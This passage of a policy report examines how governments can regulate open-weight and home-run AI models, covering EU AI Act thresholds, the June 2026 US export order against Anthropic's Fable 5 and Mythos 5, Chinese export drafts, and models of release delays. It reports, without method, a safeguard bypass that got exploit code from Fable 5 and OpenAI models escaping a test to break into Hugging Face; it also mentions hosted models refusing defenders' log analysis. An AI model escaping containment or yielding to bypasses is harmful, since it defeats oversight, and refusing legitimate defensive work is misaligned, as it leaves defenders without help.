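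Developers can also get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds count only training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that might need 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation while running.

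The European Commission can designate an individual model below the limit as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That standard rises with the frontier, so a home-sized model that is a year behind will usually fail to qualify on ability, even if it can do everything that made last year's frontier models a systemic risk. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's impact, which may become clear only after people have downloaded it.

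Lowering the limit enough to catch home-sized models would meet Puri's objection about the burden on ordinary uses.

There is still a good case for keeping the thresholds as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Kembery adds that large training runs are expensive and hard to hide, so a regulator can watch a few companies and leave the rest alone. Ansari, who is more critical, considers thresholds insufficient by themselves but useful for picking out models that need a closer look.

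Thresholds can also give useful warning about home-sized models, which they will never cover. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. That can be months before release, as it would have been for GPT-4. A regulator that tests the model promptly after being notified learns what small models may be able to do a year or so after the release, though this only helps if somebody acts on the tests.

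### When a model runs without a provider

The Commission exercises most of its powers over general-purpose models through the provider. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the provider of an open-weight model cannot carry out such an order for copies people have already downloaded.

The Commission may have no one in Europe to contact about many of the models small enough to run on a home computer. A Chinese or Korean company that publishes a small model under a free licence doesn't have to appoint a representative in Europe, because the open-source exemption covers that duty too.

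People who alter a downloaded model rarely become providers themselves. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, that would mean training it on more than 6 trillion additional tokens. The celebrity models on Civitai, which people can reportedly make from 20 photographs, take far less computation. Anyone who does become a provider this way has to document only the changes.

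The rule sensibly spares the thousands of programmers who adapt models for ordinary purposes the paperwork required of a frontier laboratory. But it also means that someone who removes a model's safety training will usually have no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

Other companies can fill some of the gap when a model runs on rented servers. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, including checks on who is renting computing power, and found that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who rerated seven of them agreed on five. More importantly, the ratings assume a large commercial host. A host's controls can survive retraining that removes the controls built into a model, but a model on a home computer has no host to run them.

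The authorities can still act against the person using the model. The new EU ban covers using an AI system to make intimate images without consent, even if the provider built the system for something else. However, the AI Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the case of a teenager who makes such images of a classmate falls mainly under national criminal law. The police also have to find out who made the images.

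The ban also applies to developers when they release a system. They may not put it on the market if people could foreseeably use it to make such images and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them that need no "significant technical modification". Switching off a separate filter, like the one that came with Stable Diffusion, probably does not count as significant, but training a small add-on file for 15 minutes on a gaming card might. How much the developer of an open image generator has to do depends heavily on where the Commission and the courts draw that line, and they have faced this question only since 2 December 2026.

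## What happened when governments acted fast in 2026

The EU's fastest change to the AI Act took about eight months. In June 2026, the US government got two frontier models switched off worldwide three days after their release. It used an existing law, and it had to write to only one company because Anthropic controlled all access to both models.

### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit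 the flaw.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everybody.

| Date | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (closed) | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
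|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both | not yet out |
| 12 June | the letter arrives and Anthropic switches both off | not yet out |
| 13 June | off | Z.ai opens it to paying subscribers |
| 16 June | off | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 26 June | selected American organisations may use Mythos 5 again | anyone can download it |
| 30 June | the government lifts the controls | anyone can download it |
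| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | anyone can download it |

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts of how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

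Anthropic then tested that claim and found that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to gain from this result, and the government may have worried more about what else the same weakness could let people do. But if the tests are right, the order took away an ability that people could still get from other models, including one from a Chinese company the order didn't affect.

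Access came back in stages. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

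### Whether using a model counts as an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular product. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

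Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national and named no such use. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The harder legal problem is whether Anthropic exported anything. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users send prompts and receive answers, and never see the weights or the code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

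The department's best reply is that foreign laboratories can use the answers for distillation, so access gradually gives away the technology. But the rules on ordinary software don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable form with a foreigner as an export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

Rozenshtein is more favourable to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the model. Export law fits the weights best, but Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's control, so a rule about them would have affected only the company's foreign staff. Dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify.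 In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had obeyed the order while disputing it. A government that tried this again could therefore count on acting quickly, but it could not be confident of winning in court.

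### Why the same order could not stop GLM-5.2

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers the day after the letter. In its announcement, reproduced in *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, the company promised "radical openness" in the face of foreign restrictions and set the launch for 5:21 that evening. If that was Beijing time, the launch came exactly twelve hours after Anthropic received its letter. Z.ai must have finished training the model well before then, so the order could have affected only the timing and publicity of the launch.

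The weights for GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June, four days after the order, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. By the next day, nine companies were selling access to the model through OpenRouter (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). To take GLM-5.2 away from its users, a government would have had to stop all nine companies from hosting it and find everyone who had downloaded the weights.

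American export rules exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. Reddie notes that open-weight models have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain a file after publication. The fastest legal tool available therefore worked against a model that its developer monitored, but had no effect on one that nobody could monitor once people had copies.

Fable 5 scored well above GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, so GLM-5.2 was no substitute for it. Few households could run GLM-5.2. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 377 GB at four bits per weight, enough to fill twelve RTX 5090s, which cost about $24,000 in total. In June, the difference between the two models mattered mainly to companies, researchers and well-funded criminals.

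Hosted access also limits the harm from a government's mistakes. If the June order was a mistake, it affected Anthropic's customers for only 19 days. A government can reasonably act on thin evidence when it can reverse the decision. With open weights, it has to decide before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model, a severe form of Collingridge's dilemma.

The order did hurt defenders, because Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's tests about five months after Mythos 5 was released, so those two weeks were roughly a tenth of the defenders' head start. The order didn't restrict Anthropic's other models, so the loss was smaller if the partners kept using the older Mythos Preview.

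### China's talks and its October draft

Chinese officials were considering limits of their own at about the same time. Reuters reported in July that they had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai where they discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that officials at these meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

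Despite the talks, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, three weeks after the Reuters report. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it.

Cheung and Wang explain why it might. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and publishing their models lets programmers everywhere help improve them. Published weights also allow Chinese chipmakers to tune their hardware to the best domestic models. A Z.ai manager gave the commercial reason that many American customers would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service. An engineer at the same company thought publication changed little for China's security, because few people can run such large models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. That argument will weaken as smaller models catch up.

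Some Chinese scholars want more control. In May, at a meeting organised by China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed stricter rules for more sensitive models. Developers of basic models would file paperwork, while developers of frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology at the core of national security would mostly stay unpublished. By late July the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public through a commentary account it runs. Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was moving towards this approach but had not yet put it into law.

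On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. It excludes access through APIs, websites and apps, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models that run on their developers' servers. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the technologies banned from export outright would include the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work.

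The draft exempts anything already public through an open-source release or an academic paper, and the ministry promises simplified licensing for new exports of open-source technology. A developer that wanted to publish a model containing restricted technology might therefore need permission first, even if permission were easy to get. This could become a real check before publication or a form that officials always approve. The ministry says most AI technology would remain free to export.

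The American order and the Chinese draft are nearly opposites. The Commerce Department restricted hosted access under rules that exempt published weights, while the Chinese ministry would exempt hosted access and might require a licence before publication. This is partly because the Americans feared what foreigners might do with Fable 5's answers, whereas the Chinese ministry mainly wants to keep valuable technology from leaving the country. The ministry also mentions misuse, including systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves.

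GLM-5.3's weights had been public for seven weeks when the draft appeared, so the exemption for already-public technology would cover every copy.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued final rules by early December, five months after the July talks. Exporters have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day the draft came out, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. By early December, Chinese developers had published three of the strongest open-weight models.

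### The American dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 also started an argument in Washington. In July, reports appeared that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 signatories, and Microsoft's copy now lists more than 200, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

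The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that the benefits justify these risks because universities and small firms can build on a strong model without paying frontier prices, and customers keep control of their data. They add that defenders can use models as capable as the attackers' to study attacks. The companies also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

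The June order is good evidence for that last argument, although the letter doesn't mention it. Anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model in an afternoon because of a dispute they had no part in. Nobody could have cut off a company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines in this way.

The claim about defenders is weaker. Mozilla's surge of security fixes in April came after it got early access to a closed model, which attackers could not use. Open weights give attackers and defenders the same tool at the same time. They most help defenders who would never get onto a list of trusted partners, who may include the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

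Anthropic did not sign. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He also argued that it would not stop China's government from building powerful models for its army, because the government could train them in secret.

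Amodei asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. His strongest argument against the letter is that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon fairly quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. If so, giving everybody the same model would favour attackers. He wants models tested for this risk before release, and accepts that testing would work only if China took part.

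Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, and Chinese open-weight ones undercut its prices. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the smaller signatories make money by hosting open ones. These interests are a reason to give test results more weight than the number of signatures, though they don't show that either side is wrong.

On 20 November, two House committees published a report that makes the best case for limiting Chinese models in particular. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress's intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committees add that Chinese models may behave differently in ways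 that ordinary tests miss. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere among the report's examples of US companies that use Chinese models.

The comparison with Huawei is useful but imperfect, because a downloaded model runs on the customer's own computers without needing to contact China, and many companies can easily switch to another model. Switching is harder for companies that have spent months retraining their current model. The argument is about dependence and hidden faults, and is no reason to expect a ban on business use to make criminals less dangerous.

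### What Washington did next

In early June, the White House ordered a system for testing advanced models before release, and officials presented it to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework is voluntary, provides for a 30-day government review, and covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It expressly does not restrict open models after their release. According to an analysis from Fudan University, a practical reason for treating closed models differently is that a company like OpenAI controls its weights and release date, so the government can test the model first.

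That reason applies only after the weights are published. Moonshot and Z.ai each had a finished model for days or weeks before that, and a government with authority over them could have tested it then. The American government has no such authority over Chinese laboratories, and companies like Moonshot have little reason to volunteer. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials at the same August meeting told companies they were considering an extension to open-weight models, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days later.

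None of the other proposals had produced a general limit on open weights by early December:

- In July, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, after OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes the proposal. It could work on a hosted model, but nobody can shut down a private copy from a distance.
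- In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones moved forward in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
- In November officials discussed making companies say on their websites if they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

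The government also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that it had not done so by mid-October. The list would fit poorly because it mainly governs what Americans send to a company, and downloading a model sends the company almost nothing. Powers over foreign technology in American supply chains would fit better, but they rest on a law that protects "informational materials", and a court might decide that published weights qualify.

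The White House accord of 29 September does not fill the gap. Six American companies signed it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes their commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

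The accord could still affect some open-weight releases indirectly. Meta and OpenAI both signed it and publish weights, so an auditor might look at how they decide what to publish. But the accord does not bind Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba, and no audit can change a model people have already downloaded.

### Where governments can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The same is true of other rules. The speeds in the table apply only if the government already has the legal power it needs.

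| Point of control | How fast it can act | Effect on a copy already running offline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | days to order a delay, about a month for a review | none, though it can prevent the copy from existing |
| Hosting companies and download sites | hours to days | none |
| Business purchasing | months for a rule, years to replace what companies already use | ends use by companies that obey |
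| Chip supply | days for an order, much longer to affect new models | none |

A government can keep a model off home computers altogether only if it acts before release. A 30-day review would add noticeably to an open-weight lag of four to six months, and Moonshot's eleven-day wait and Z.ai's two-week wait show that developers can tolerate some delay. But a US or EU review can't delay a release in China. The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, but these don't extend to testing each other's models.

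After a model is published, governments can act most effectively through the companies that host it. The June order shows how quickly an operator can cut off access, and most of the controls in Ansari's catalogue depend on a large host. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes an order the administration considered in 2025, which would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

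Such a rule would matter more for advanced hacking, which still needs a very large model, than for fraud, which may not need one. It would also become less effective over time, because hosting controls cover most users of a given ability only until a model that runs on a home computer has it too, perhaps 7 to 18 months after the first open-weight model. People with expensive workstations could avoid the controls from the start, and anyone could try a host in another country.

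Download sites can remove a file within minutes of deciding to, but this mainly stops casual users.

Purchasing rules are unusual because they can affect a model that runs offline. If the government forbids its suppliers to use Qwen, a supplier that wants to keep its contracts has to delete Qwen from its servers, even if nobody outside could have detected it. Officials first need to know who uses which models, and the House committees found that much of the use is hard to track. A disclosure rule would help, but it wouldn't reveal what private individuals run on their laptops, and criminals would ignore it.

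Chip controls are the slowest of the four. The Commerce Department can block a sale with one letter, but laboratories keep training with the chips they already have. Cheung and Wang cite an estimate by DeepSeek's founder that China has only 5 percent of America's computing power, which he thinks leaves it two years behind. But on AISI's cyber tests, the best Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind. Distillation may explain part of the difference, as Amodei argues, and so may smuggled chips and better training methods.

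The controls may still have lengthened the lag, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. They do not affect gaming cards that people already own.

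## Models of what a delay is worth

Chip controls, staged releases and reviews before publication can delay the spread of an AI ability but rarely prevent it. Several researchers have modelled when such a delay helps. Their answers depend mostly on who has to wait and what others do in the meantime.

### Why leaders stay ahead while abilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the fact that AI models get cheaper to train each year, as chips fall in price and training methods improve. It separates two effects of this, following *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount reaches a higher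 level. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, when $1,000 could train a better one.

Suppose that a large company, a smaller firm and an individual each keep their spending constant, and that a dangerous ability appears at a fixed level of performance. The company reaches that level first, then the firm, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the company has developed newer abilities. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in a few companies that a government can watch. Pilz and colleagues call the time before such an ability reaches malicious users the "critical period".

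The basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The last assumption matters most for home computers. If the computation needed to train a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and the price of computation halves every two years, training costs fall about 8.5-fold a year. An ability that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after a little over two years and $1,000 after more than five. The actual lag for consumers is closer to one year, because a well-funded company trains a small model and everyone else downloads it.

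Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This fails where attack is much easier than defence. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

### Diminishing returns and the governance window

The leaders' advantage may also shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base this argument on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They use a published formula in which C is the number of training operations:

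loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation removes the 1.7. Ten times as much computation cuts the rest, the avoidable loss, by only 30 percent.

The simulation compares a "meek" developer, who always has $1,000 to train a model, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4 times a year) and better methods (2.8 times). The meek developer's effective computation therefore grows 3.9 times a year and the leader's 14 times. If C₀ is what $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ operations, the gap after t years is:

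gap = 1,070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

| Year | Meek developer's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, because the leader has almost nothing left to gain. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", when regulators can concentrate on a few organisations and those organisations can work out safety procedures. The window also lets a small group accumulate power. Its length is very uncertain, since an older estimate of the exponent puts the peak at about ten years.

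The meek developer's lag in time keeps growing even as the gap in loss disappears. By the same arithmetic, it reaches the leader's year-3 level in year 5.8 and the leader's year-10 level in year 19.3. A lead that persists in months is therefore not evidence against the theory. The open-weight lag has not grown nearly this fast, probably because companies such as Moonshot, which keep training larger models, aren't meek.

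The leaders' advantage in ability has not disappeared either. On Epoch AI's index, the best home-sized model listed was about 13 points behind the frontier in August 2025 and about 17 points behind in July 2026, though the list had no home-sized model newer than April. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100, but closes on a measure without one only if that measure grows extremely slowly with computation. Combined scales of ability like Epoch AI's rise roughly with the logarithm of computation, which is fast enough for the gap to last.

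The choice of measure matters most for long tasks, such as the simulated attacks, where small differences in reliability add up. A model that errs on 1 percent of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while one that errs on 0.1 percent has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. The two models would score nearly the same on a test of short questions.

For policy, Fogelson and colleagues separate harms that need only a fixed level of ability, such as reproducing a known software flaw, from those that depend on outdoing an active defender. Small developers eventually reach any fixed level, so a delay only postpones the first kind of harm, but a lead may last where the harm depends on outdoing a defender. They also warn that the frontier can pull ahead for a long time before the gap closes, so its lead in 2026 doesn't show whether the gap will eventually close or persist.

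Both papers assume that better methods help small developers as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the paper's experiments and review of other work accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. The largest improvements mainly helped people with a lot of computing power. This would slow someone training a model on a small budget much more than someone downloading one that a large company had trained. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

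*Meek Models* also considers people who only run models, for whom the gap closes sooner because the price of running models falls so fast. But home computers are limited by memory rather than price. In the paper's data, cheap models had nearly caught up with the best on MMLU-Pro by 2025, but the gap for models with few parameters seemed constant or growing.

### Who has to wait

Commey models whom withholding an AI model delays, using three main groups. Sophisticated attackers can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations and often lack the attackers' other ways of getting a model.

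While a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that within each group, anyone still searching has a constant monthly chance of finding one, and that the two groups' searches are independent. If a group's average wait is w months, the share still without a substitute after t months is e^(−t/w). Publishing the model helps only those still without a substitute, so it helps the slower group more. If defenders are slower, withholding the model delays them longer than it delays the sophisticated attackers.

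Something like this happened after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company tried to use hosted frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is one incident, and as Commey says, it doesn't show that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack.

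In this example, which uses invented numbers, skilled attackers find a substitute after 6 months on average and defenders after 18, while casual attackers never find one. Over the first h months, withholding delays a group by an average of w × (1 − e^(−h/w)) months, where w is the group's average time to find a substitute.

| Group | Average delay over six months | Average delay if a rival publishes an equal model after three months |
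|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 3.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Defenders | 5.1 months | 2.8 months |
| Casual attackers | 6 months | 3 months |

Suppose that each month of access lets skilled attackers do 10 units of damage and casual attackers 5, and lets defenders prevent 12. Withholding avoids 68 units of damage (3.8 × 10 + 6 × 5) and gives up 61 units of protection (5.1 × 12), for a net gain of 7. There is a gain even though withholding delays defenders longer than skilled attackers, because it also holds back casual attackers for all six months. But if open weights were worth 2 units a month to ordinary users, who also have to wait, they would lose 12 units over the six months, and the net gain would become a net loss of 5.

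A rival's release after three months cuts the original gain from 7 units to 5, and from then on withholding achieves nothing. Commey's basic model leaves out events like this, which give every group a substitute on the same day, even though the releases of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were both events of this kind.

Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards were best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent, and weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These figures aren't probabilities, and they change with the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. Permanent control was best in 8 percent of cases with narrower ranges and 32 percent with wider ones. The model is more useful as a list of what to measure, starting with how long each group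 takes to find a substitute, which nobody has measured.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should worry less about preventing the spread of AI abilities and more about using the time before it happens. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can keep track of who builds frontier models because building one always takes enormous resources. Controls on a fixed ability have to cover more and more people as it gets cheaper every year.

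Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, real nuclear controls have been extremely costly, but governments could enforce them to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

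An "adaptation buffer" is the time between when we learn what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when they can do it. Toner would use it to train the operators of power and water systems, build new security tools, plan for recovery after a large attack, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Many of these measures don't require AI. Toner, who isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, offers them as a sketch.

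Governments can lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying open releases or forecasting abilities earlier. Toner therefore accepts some withholding, but only to gain time for other work. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do. Özcan and colleagues say preparation must reinforce the governance of advanced models, not replace it.

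The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes adaptation more broadly, including measures that make a shock less likely or less severe, keep essential services running during it, or leave society less vulnerable to the next one. Tse and colleagues include adaptation in the decision to publish, so a model that is too dangerous to release in an unprepared society can be acceptable to release in a well-prepared one.

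The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that keeping models from bad actors may divert resources from upgrading computer infrastructure. The most serious objection to Toner's approach is that the buffer may be too short. Toner concedes that it may be, especially if several threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

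### What fits into four to seven months

For hacking, the buffer is roughly the four to seven months that AISI measured. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender puts protection in place before an attacker finds a substitute and before the model becomes public:

chance = d ÷ (d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s) × window))

Here d is one divided by the average time the defender needs, and s is one divided by the attacker's average wait. The table assumes attackers need six months on average to find another route. That figure and the two longer defence times are invented.

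| Defence | Average time needed | Chance with a 4-month window | Chance with a 7-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a software fix | 2 months | 70% | 74% |
| Reorganising a company's security | 12 months | 21% | 28% |
| Replacing old equipment | 36 months | 8% | 11% |

Three extra months help very little with any of these, and faster work helps more. If the company could reorganise its security in 6 months instead of 12, its chance of finishing within a four-month window would rise from 21 to 37 percent. The figures for equipment are probably too high, because the formula assumes that a job can finish at any moment, and a three-year project rarely finishes in its fourth month.

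The two months for a software fix come from industry data cited in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which put the software sector's average at about 63 days. The paper models a game in which a laboratory chooses how long defenders have a new AI model before attackers get it. In this game, giving it to both at once led to more attacks and hardly helped defenders. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two.

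A head start of 24 weeks, or five and a half months, only just fits the measured interval. The game also assumes that attackers always stay one generation behind, so it doesn't account for a rival's release. Its estimates of what each model can do come from a panel of five experts, all simulated by GPT-5.1. Its treatment of patching is also optimistic, because it assumes that everybody has installed a fix by day 63, which is only the average. If patching times instead followed the pattern in Commey's model, with the same average, about 14 percent of systems would still lack the fix after four months and 3 percent after seven. Out of a million computers, an attacker could still break into 30,000 after seven months.

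Patching is therefore the best use of a short buffer, along with measures that need no new equipment, such as rehearsing a recovery plan. But a three-year programme to replace old machines that no longer receive fixes would have to start 29 to 32 months before the frontier model appeared. In an April 2026 letter to business leaders, the UK government reported AISI's estimate that frontier cyber abilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, officials would have to approve the programme seven or eight doublings in advance, when nobody could say much about the model it was meant to guard against.

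Most laws don't fit within the buffer either, since even the EU's fast amendment to the AI Act took eight months. In that time, a government can realistically only use powers it already has, pay for work that is ready to begin, and warn the people who run important systems. Before a particular threat appears, it could also pass a law that lets an agency act once tests find that a model has an ability named in the law. The agency would then only have to test the model and make a decision when it arrived, though legislators would have to guess which abilities to name.
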